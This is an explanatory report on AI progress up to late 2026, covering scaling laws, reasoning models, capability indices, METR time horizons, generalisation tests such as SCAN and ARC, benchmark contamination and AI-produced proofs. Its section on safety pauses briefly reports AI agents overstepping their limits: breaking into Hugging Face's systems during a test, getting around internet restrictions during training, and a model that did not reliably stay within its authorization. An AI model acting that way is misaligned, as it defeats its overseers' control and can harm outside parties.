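Two days later, Reuters reported delays and disappointing results at several laboratories that were trying to surpass GPT-4. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that May, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. On 13 November, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's Orion had struggled with coding questions unlike those in its training, that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations, and that Anthropic had delayed a larger version of Claude.

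Altman answered on X that week that "there is no wall", but gave no figures. Dario Amodei, a co-author of Kaplan's paper who by then ran Anthropic, was more guarded in his interview with Lex Fridman. He said that scaling laws were not laws of the universe, and that he would bet on them continuing but was not certain.

The reports relied largely on unnamed employees, but they agreed across several companies, so the new models had probably disappointed the people building them. The reports did not show that the scaling law had failed, because none of them gave the models' losses. The losses could have fallen as the law predicted while the models became less useful than the companies had hoped. Sutskever's remark was about pre-training, and he told Reuters that everyone was now looking for the next thing to scale.

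### Reasoning models, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Two months before the reports, OpenAI had released a preview of o1, a reasoning model. Developers could try to improve such models by putting extra computation into reinforcement learning or into longer thinking about each answer. In remarks included in the Reuters report, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds had improved its play as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it for 100,000 times longer. A poker program can search through the consequences of each bet, so the comparison does not apply directly to language models. But OpenAI's charts for o1 showed accuracy in a mathematics competition rising with more computation for either reinforcement learning or thinking.

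OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 under the name GPT-4.5. It was the company's largest model and cost customers 30 times as much per input token as GPT-4o. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, GPT-4.5 scores 137.6, about eight points above the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. OpenAI's much cheaper o3-mini, a reasoning model released a month earlier, scores 141.5. Larger pre-training had produced a better model, as the scaling law predicts, but training a smaller model to reason was better value. In April, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for developers.

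GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, after Altman had compared it to an expert with a PhD in any subject. Some disappointed users disliked its colder tone and missed the older models, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT and then restored for paying customers. The software that chose between a fast version and a slower, more capable one also broke on the first day, which Altman said made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

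Epoch's index helps explain why the verdicts on GPT-5 differed so much. GPT-5 scored 150, which is 24 points above GPT-4 but only three points above o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. People who had already used o3 saw a small improvement. Marcus compared GPT-5 with GPT-4 and still found the gain too small.

That September, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5. Their estimate supports Mowshowitz's reply to Marcus about the model's size. The researchers thought OpenAI had put extra computation into reinforcement learning because it gave larger gains for the money and took less time than another huge pre-training run. They expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs later, because reinforcement learning would not stay cheap.

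If reinforcement learning takes up 1 per cent of the training computation, using ten times as much adds only 9 per cent to the total. If it takes up half, using ten times as much makes the total 5.5 times as large. A new technique can therefore bring rapid progress while it uses a small share of the computation and slower progress once it uses a large share.

### Thinking time, data and power

Pre-training is a one-off expense that a developer can spread over all its customers, but if a model thinks for 100 times as long, every answer requires about 100 times as much computation. Ord argues that only a few people may therefore be able to afford the best results when they first appear. He also estimated from OpenAI's charts that 10 times as much reinforcement learning gave roughly the same gain as letting the model think for three times as long. By that estimate, matching the gain from 100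 times as much thinking time would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

Meanwhile, the price of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark has fallen quickly. In 2025 Epoch AI found that it had dropped by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the benchmark. In the most extreme example, a run of o3 at its highest setting on Chollet's puzzles cost thousands of dollars per puzzle in December 2024, and in early 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got a better score at 52 cents per puzzle. A high price for a record is therefore weak evidence that the ability will stay expensive. Ord's point still applies to the newest results, which people usually cite as evidence of rapid progress.

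The supply of text is a firmer limit. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that usable public text written by people amounted to about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use it up between 2026 and 2032. That is about 210 times the text used to train Chinchilla. Under the rule that model size and text grow equally, training on that much text would take about 45,000 times the computation. If computation grew four to five times a year from 2022, developers would reach that level in 2029 or 2030. Sutskever told a conference in December 2024 that data was the fossil fuel of AI and that there was only one internet.

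Developers can also train on pictures and video, on text that models write, and on problems whose answers a computer can check. But these sources do not replace ordinary text for every purpose. Checkable problems, for example, are plentiful in mathematics and programming but scarce in subjects such as history or management, so progress may become more uneven across subjects as developers rely on them.

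Electricity and chips also limit the size of training runs. Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that developers could probably carry out a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's by 2030, if they were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars and could get several gigawatts of power. That would cut the loss by about 37 per cent under the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, but by much less under the later formula, which includes a minimum loss.

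### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark can measure progress for long, because models eventually solve nearly all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50. Its statistical model gives each AI system a capability score C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and estimates both from the results. The expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a measures how sharply that benchmark separates strong systems from weak ones. Because many systems have taken several benchmarks in common, Epoch can compare systems that never took the same test. Globaia, a site that charts AI progress, notes that the scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the distance between two scores has a meaning. Epoch also refits the whole index when it adds models, which can move old scores by a few points.

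GPT-4 scored 125.8 in one edition, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 when OpenAI released it in September 2026. But the best score barely moved in the year after GPT-4, from 126.2 in March 2023 to 126.5 in February 2024, according to Epoch AI, so talk of a plateau in early 2024 had a basis. Since the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. Epoch puts the rate for models without reasoning training at 6 points a year, in a series that ends with GPT-4.5.

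This comparison supports both sides in the dispute of November 2024. Progress from the old recipe was less than half as fast, but the field as a whole sped up. Reasoning training may not account for all of the difference, because in another analysis Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1. After that date, the best score rose about 90 per cent faster than before, at about 15 points a year.

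The index's overall score also hides differences between subjects. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 overall in a slightly later edition of the index, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but 167 for software.

Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record to 174 in November 2026, according to Globaia. That is 24 points above GPT-5 in 15 months, or about 19 a year, which is faster than the trend. One record is too little to show that the pace has changed for good. The index also covers only what benchmarks measure. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

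### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people first carry out software, machine learning and security tasks while METR records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. For each model, METR fits a curve that can be written as

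P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where P is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t. The steepness b and the horizon h come from the fit. When t equals h, P is 50 per cent, so h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the task, and a model usually finishes the work several times faster than a person would.

On the version of its test introduced in January, METR (2026) estimated 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. In February METR estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, then lowered this to about 12 in March after correcting a mistake in its analysis. That spring it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Estimates of the recent doubling time range from about three to four and a half months. But METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the test contains too few tasks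 that long. Results could therefore level off above that point even if models were still improving.

Marcus's objection to tests that require only 50 per cent success applies to this headline figure. The choice of threshold can change which model looks better. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, the model's 50 per cent horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon was 27 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter 50 per cent horizon, at 2 hours 42 minutes, but a slightly longer 80 per cent horizon, at 32 minutes.

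METR replies that the trends at 50 and 80 per cent are very similar, and expects the same at higher levels. It does not report a 99 per cent horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 to 99 per cent gives a horizon of about seven seconds, a figure the existing data can hardly support. The 50 per cent in a 50 per cent horizon is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Marcus is right that a user cannot tell from the headline figure which group a new task belongs to.

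Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. He found that tasks taking humans two minutes are almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This weakens comparisons between the early and later parts of METR's chart, but not the recent gains, which lie above 30 minutes.

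*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blog post by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, tests how much uncertainty in the time people take to complete tasks affects METR's results. METR averages the times of people who succeeded. Accounting for failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the differences between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could distort the trend.

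*METR Time Horizons* estimated early in 2026 that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027 because of the budget effect, since reinforcement learning would by then take up a large share of computation. METR's newer tests, which use longer and more open-ended tasks, show no clear sign of that slowdown so far. They were published in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did much worse at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

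The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks that even the measured horizons are misleading. He compared forecasts based on METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google had released about their own use of AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could do with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. He blames a bias in benchmarks, which favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong.

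METR largely accepts that point. It has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and says its horizons describe what a newcomer without background knowledge could do. Naam's evidence is stronger against people who extend METR's line to predict imminent automation than against the line itself. His evidence covers only a few months and includes little from Anthropic, which has released less detailed data. It also shows progress, though slower than the forecasts predicted.

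### Anthropic's unreleased models

Public benchmarks only cover models that outsiders can use. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. According to Globaia, Anthropic's models improved by about 15 points a year on the company's version of the Epoch index before October 2025, and by about 29 points a year since. The ratio is 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but it would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times.

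METR concluded that faster growth in training computation did not cause the change. It thought most of the current speed-up probably came from Anthropic's researchers using AI in their own work. If so, models can improve faster without faster growth in computation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The unreleased models make that reading harder to defend.

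The evidence has serious gaps, however. Anthropic removed from the public report most of what METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, who led the 2020 scaling research with Kaplan and later co-founded Anthropic, defended this by saying the details would help competitors go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He acknowledged that it made METR's work harder to check. The ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models in the trend. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, in which case the trend in its own models would overstate the field's acceleration.

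### Safety pauses and the missing release

In 2026 developers also began holding models back for safety reasons, so a gap between releases is harder to interpret. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on internet access during training, OpenAI suspended all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

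On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do. A highly capable model can still fail such a test, so the decision is not evidence that OpenAI had run out of ways to improve its models. It could, however, support the criticism that the company could not make its models trustworthy enough to release.

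Outsiders also can't assume that every delay has a safety cause, since a company with a disappointing model would have a reason to claim one. The way to tell is to compare unreleased models on the same tests, as METR did at Anthropic. OpenAI's interruption was short enough that Hong could include GPT-6.2 Astra in her November tests.

A longer slowdown in Epoch's index may be harder to interpret. In September Amodei called on the leading laboratories to slow down together, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If they do, the index could rise more slowly in 2027 even if larger models and more reinforcement learning still worked as well as before.

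## Can the systems solve problems unlike those they were trained on?

Higher benchmark scores do not refute Marcus's main objection, because a system can improve on a test by training on more examples that resemble its questions. Critics say neural networks interpolate, meaning they blend the answers to similar training examples. Defenders say networks also learn rules and apply them to new cases. Both methods answer familiar questions correctly, so researchers need questions on which the two would give different answers.

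### How a test can separate rules from resemblance

Suppose a program learns from examples that 2 goes with 4, 5 with 25 and 9 with 81. If it has learned to square numbers, it will give 10,000 for 100. If it has only drawn a smooth curve through the examples, it may be very accurate between 2 and 9 and badly wrong at 100. Testing it on 100 can show which it has done, but testing it on 7 cannot, because either method could give a good answer there.

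It is harder to say what lies between the examples when they are pictures or text. In geometry, interpolation means estimating a value at a point inside the region enclosed by the known points. Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued in 2021 that new examples almost never fall inside that region when the data have more than about 100 dimensions, because the number of examples needed to enclose a new one grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A photograph has thousands of dimensions. In this sense every image classifier, including the one that mistook a plastic turtle for a rifle, extrapolates whenever it labels a new photograph. The dispute is therefore about cases that differ in kind from the training examples, and geometry alone is not enough to identify them.

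A fair test on unfamiliar problems needs training examples that settle what the rule is. Otherwise no answer is wrong, which was a weakness of Marcus's even-number experiment. The new problems should not be harder for an unrelated reason, such as longer sums. The tester also has to know what the system has already seen. Outsiders rarely know this about large language models, because developers do not publish their training text.

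### SCAN, the made-up command language

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni invented a language called SCAN, so they knew exactly what their networks had seen. It consists of 20,910 commands, each with one correct sequence of actions. "Jump twice" means jumping two times. "Walk left" means turning left and then walking, and "walk around left" means doing that four times, which completes a circle. "Look after run" means running and then looking. The networks were recurrent, a type common before transformers. They take in a command word by word and then produce the actions one by one.

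In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Lake and Baroni first trained networks on a random 80 per cent of the commands and tested them on the rest. The best network got 99.8 per cent right. They then trained networks on all the commands without "jump", plus "jump" on its own, and tested them on commands that combined "jump" with other words. The design that had done best overall got 0.08 per cent right, and no design got more than 1.2 per cent.

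When the newly introduced command was "turn left", accuracy was about 90 per cent. Turning left is also part of "walk left" and many other commands, so the networks had produced that action in many contexts, but they had produced a jump in only one. The networks also did poorly on longer sequences of actions. After training on commands that required up to 22 actions, they got at most 21 per cent right on commands that required 24 to 48.

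A person who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately knows how to dax twice. The networks could not do the same, but the random split between training and test commands had hidden this failure because almost every test command closely resembled one in the training set.

Other researchers soon passed the new-verb test. In 2020 Jacob Andreas of MIT generated extra training examples by putting words into sentences where similar words had appeared, which raised accuracy to 87 per cent. That year Xinyun Chen and colleagues had a network operate a small symbolic machine and got every SCAN test right, though the machine supplied much of the structure. In 2022 researchers at Google gave an OpenAI language model 14 worked examples and prompts that made it split each command into shorter ones. The model got at least 99 per cent right on the length test, against 16 per cent with ordinary step-by-step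 prompting. But people had designed the splitting method, and SCAN had been online for more than four years, so the model's training data may have included it.

Lake and Baroni published their own solution in Nature in 2023. They trained an ordinary transformer on a long series of tasks in which the words kept changing their meanings. A network that had memorized the meaning of "jump" would fail the next task, so training pushed the network to work out each meaning from the examples it was given. The trained network had an error rate below 1 per cent on the new-verb test, but it failed every item of the length test. An ordinary network can therefore learn to apply a rule to a new word, which the 1998 and 2018 experiments had put in doubt, but this one could handle only the kind of novelty it had practised.

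### School problems with altered details

Outsiders cannot control what a commercial model trains on, but they can alter a well-known question and see whether the model still answers correctly. GSM8K is a widely used set of about 8,500 school word problems in arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic* (October 2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 of them into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. They tested more than 20 models, and most did worse on the new versions, though the strongest barely changed. OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 95.2 to 94.9 per cent, while Gemma 2, a small Google model, fell from 87 to 79.

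Mirzadeh and colleagues then added a sentence that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy on such problems fell to about 63 per cent for GPT-4o and about 77 per cent for OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, while Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini lost more than 65 percentage points. The team concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data.

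Tests that change the names and numbers in problems are weak evidence. If a model has a 95 per cent chance of solving each problem, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 100), or about two percentage points, so small differences between versions can be due to chance. Desi Ivanova and two co-authors made this criticism in 2025 and noted that some of the new numbers were larger than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder.

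The kiwi result is much too large to be chance, but its meaning is less certain. School problems seldom contain useless facts, so a pupil might also assume that the five small kiwis matter, and Apple did not test people on the same questions. Still, a model that has learned the rule for addition and knows that small kiwis are kiwis should not subtract them, so the experiment shows that these models often relied on the usual form of a question.

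### The Illusion of Thinking

Apple's next test used puzzles whose difficulty the researchers could raise step by step without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The player moves one disk at a time and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 and ten take 1,023. The other puzzles involved swapping checkers, stacking blocks and ferrying pairs of people across a river.

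*The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), by Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, compared reasoning models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with versions of them without reasoning, running each puzzle 25 times at each size. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary versions did about as well while writing far less text. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Both kinds failed completely on larger ones, starting at around ten disks in the Tower of Hanoi. As the puzzles neared the size at which they failed, the reasoning models began to write less. Giving them the solution method in the prompt barely helped.

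Another of Apple's observations supports the critics more strongly than the collapse does. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi before its first mistake, but only about four in a river-crossing puzzle that needs 11. Hanoi solutions are common on the internet, while the larger river puzzles are rare.

The best-known reply came within days from Alex Lawsen, who listed Claude as a co-author and later said he had meant the paper partly as a joke. It contained errors, but one objection was correct. With a boat that holds three, no solution exists for six or more pairs, and Apple had marked the models wrong for not finding one. Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of space. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, or over 300,000 tokens at about ten tokens a move, and Claude could write only 64,000. But ten disks need only about 10,000 tokens, so the limit cannot explain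 the failures there. Apple's strict marking may explain some of them, because a model that gets 99.9 per cent of moves right will complete the 1,023 moves for ten disks without a mistake only about 36 per cent of the time.

When Lawsen asked the models for a program instead of a list of moves, they wrote one that solved the puzzle with 15 disks. A general program is good evidence that a model has learned the rule, but this one is a standard textbook exercise.

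A Spanish team led by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela reran part of the experiment in July 2025. Models that solved the Tower of Hanoi in stages, which removed the space problem, still failed at about eight disks. When the team used only river crossings that have a solution, the models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better*, Apple saw models stopping early as a simple failure, while the team saw it as a learned strategy for problems the model was unlikely to finish.

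That November, researchers at Cognizant completed a 20-disk tower, over a million moves, without an error. They asked a small OpenAI model for each move separately and chose among several answers by vote. They supplied the method, so the result shows that a system can follow a known rule reliably but doesn't show whether it can discover one. All these replies used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show where the reasoning models of 2026 would fail.

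### The ARC puzzles

Chollet designed ARC so that each puzzle has its own rule, which a solver must work out on the spot. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured input and output grids, each grid no larger than 30 by 30 cells. The solver then gets a new input and must produce the whole output, usually with two attempts.

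In one of the public puzzles, every input has three rows of three cells and every output has nine rows of nine. Here X marks a coloured cell and a dot a black one:

```
Input     Output
X X .     X X . X X . . . .
. . .     . . . . . . . . .
. . X     . . X . . X . . .
          . . . . . . . . .
          . . . . . . . . .
          . . . . . . . . .
          . . . . . . X X .
          . . . . . . . . .
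          . . . . . . . . X
```

The output consists of nine blocks, arranged like the nine cells of the input. Each block is a copy of the entire input if its matching cell is coloured, and black if the cell is black. A person usually sees this rule after two or three examples. A system that only looks for similar grids gets little help from them, because the next puzzle has a different rule.

For years hardly any program could solve the ARC puzzles. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent by searching through combinations of hand-written operations on grids, and GPT-3 solved none. The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, in March 2025. It made sure that people could solve every puzzle, though the average person solved about 60 per cent.

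| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Contest winner | 20% | |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | |
| December 2024 | OpenAI o3, preview | 75.7% to 87.5% | |
| May 2025 | OpenAI o3, as released | 53% | 3% |
| December 2025 | Contest winner | | 24% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | | 52.9% |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 77% |
| December 2026 | Contest winner | | 91.25% |

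The contest entries and the commercial models are tested on different hidden puzzles, so their scores are only roughly comparable. Scores have still risen strikingly fast. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, lists GPT-5.1 at 17.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and its successor scored three times as high a month later.

Contest entries also have to run within a fixed limit on computation. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026), the Grand Prize target was 85 per cent within that limit. Four teams passed it in 2026. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, used open-source AI without internet access and beat 3,542 other teams, according to her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that this ended the contest in its old format.

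### Whether ARC measured what Chollet meant

Some of the successes are doubtful by Chollet's own standard, which is how efficiently a system learns. OpenAI had trained the December 2024 version of o3 on three-quarters of the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, and the version it sold the following spring did much worse.

ARC Prize (2025) found a subtler problem in its review of that year's results. It gives language models each grid as rows of digits and never mentions colours, yet Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred in its reasoning to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct ARC colours for those digits. The model must have seen a lot of ARC material in training. The hidden puzzles were new to it, but they resembled the public ones closely enough for this familiarity to help. ARC Prize could not tell whether developers had included this material deliberately or how much it had raised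 the scores.

Cognizant trained a transformer with only 75 million weights on nothing but ARC puzzles. It solved about 76 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set and 17 per cent of ARC-AGI-2, so specialized training was enough for most of the first version but not for the second, at least in a model of this size. Isaac Liao's CompressARC starts with 76,000 random weights, learns from a single puzzle at a time, and solves about 20 per cent of ARC-AGI-1. Its score is low, but it is much closer to what Chollet had in mind, because it has almost no earlier experience to draw on.

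*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) named the "refinement loop" as the main advance of 2025. In this loop, a system writes a candidate solution for one puzzle, checks it against the examples, and revises it until it fits. Chollet had recommended a similar search for programs since 2017, so in one respect the systems passed his test in the way he expected.

ARC Prize accepts that reasoning models show some real ability to adapt, but still objects that they reason well only in subjects that their training covered, whereas human reasoning "is not bound to knowledge". That overstates the contrast, because people also reason better about familiar things. In Peter Wason's card experiment of 1966, only about one person in ten correctly chose which cards to turn over to check a rule about letters and numbers. When Richard Griggs and James Cox posed the same logical problem in 1982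 as a rule about drinking age, nearly three-quarters succeeded. People do, however, need far less experience than the models to become familiar with a subject.

The press still presents Chollet as a stronger critic than he now is. In October 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprinted his remark that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, which he made on a podcast in 2024, before o3. Since December 2024 his criterion has been that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that criterion, passing ARC-AGI-2 does not show that AGI has arrived as long as people can still create such tasks. ARC Prize has since done so with the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard setting (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

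### Contamination

Researchers call a benchmark contaminated when its questions or answers have entered the training data. The ARC case is unusual because the hidden puzzles themselves had not leaked. OpenAI found a clearer case in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in open-source programs that models must fix. It reported in February 2026 that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct fixes.

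These defects could make the published scores too high or too low, because a model gets credit for a repair it has memorized but may get none if it produces a different, correct one. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of programming ability, and Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September.

Contamination does not explain every success. In 2024 the company Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 new grade-school math problems to match GSM8K. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems than on the GSM8K problems, which suggests they had partly memorized the originals. The leading models did about equally well on both.

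Epoch AI's FrontierMath relies on secrecy to keep its problems out of training data. Professional mathematicians wrote the problems, and a program checks the final answers, though a correct answer does not prove that the reasoning was sound. Tier 4, the hardest part, appeared in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, of which the best model solved about 5 per cent. In June 2026 Epoch published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, with 43 problems, after correcting errors in 42 per cent of FrontierMath's problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43 in September and then the last one, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems, though it said it did not train on them, and Epoch withheld some.

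### Problems that nobody had solved

Unsolved problems are a useful test because a model cannot have memorized their answers, but a problem listed as "open" may already have a published solution. In October 2025 OpenAI's Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published work he had missed, and the claim was soon withdrawn, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts. In January 2026 Terence Tao judged that AI had solved another Erdős problem, number 728, more or less autonomously.

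OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #189* that the model had solved 90 of the top 500 open problems, using about three hours of computing per question on average. If the list of 500 was fixed in advance, the model failed on 82 per cent of it. Many manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that the rest might contain errors.

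Larger claims followed in the next seven weeks. They had undergone very different amounts of checking by early December:

| Claim | Announced | Checks by computer | Checks by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exponential time hypothesis is false (OpenAI and Anthropic) | 26 October | Lean proofs from both companies | Independent review under way |
| The Riemann hypothesis is true (Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude) | 20 November | Several independent programs | Experts confirmed the wording of the theorem; few have studied the proof |
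| VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem (OpenAI and Anthropic) | 23 November | Three independent programs for Anthropic's proof | No full review documented |

### The exponential time hypothesis

The exponential time hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n switches on or off to satisfy a list of conditions, each offering three alternatives, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off, or switch 5 is on". Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. Before 2026 the best method needed about 1.31ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.39n). Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that no method could bring the multiplier of n in the exponent, here 0.39, arbitrarily close to zero. Both companies claim to have methods that do. Hundreds of results about the difficulty of other problems depend on the hypothesis.

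Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that both companies dated their proofs to 16 October and that the proofs were almost identical. One explanation is that the necessary pieces were already in the published literature and both models could assemble them. This would still be a discovery, because no human had managed it, but it would be more a new combination of known methods than a new kind of idea.

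OpenAI's Lean version of the proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than its paper, but one that still refutes the exponential time hypothesis, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the hypothesis correctly. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are helping to organize an independent review. Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis, told AFP that he felt vindicated. Impagliazzo said he would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the proof (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026).

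While the verdict is pending, specialists describe the result differently. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, treat the hypothesis as false and show which conclusions still hold under a weaker assumption. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), from the same month, refers only to preprints that "claim to refute" it. On 3 December, Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* still called the results claims.

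Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm has no practical effect for now. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated that no algorithm of this type could beat the older methods on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 switches, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function closely related to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that, apart from a known simple series, every input that makes the function equal zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. Alpöge's proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for a person to read.

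The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code successfully, and volunteers used two tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly Mathlib's statement and not an easier one. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have been mathematically proved unable to accept a false proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

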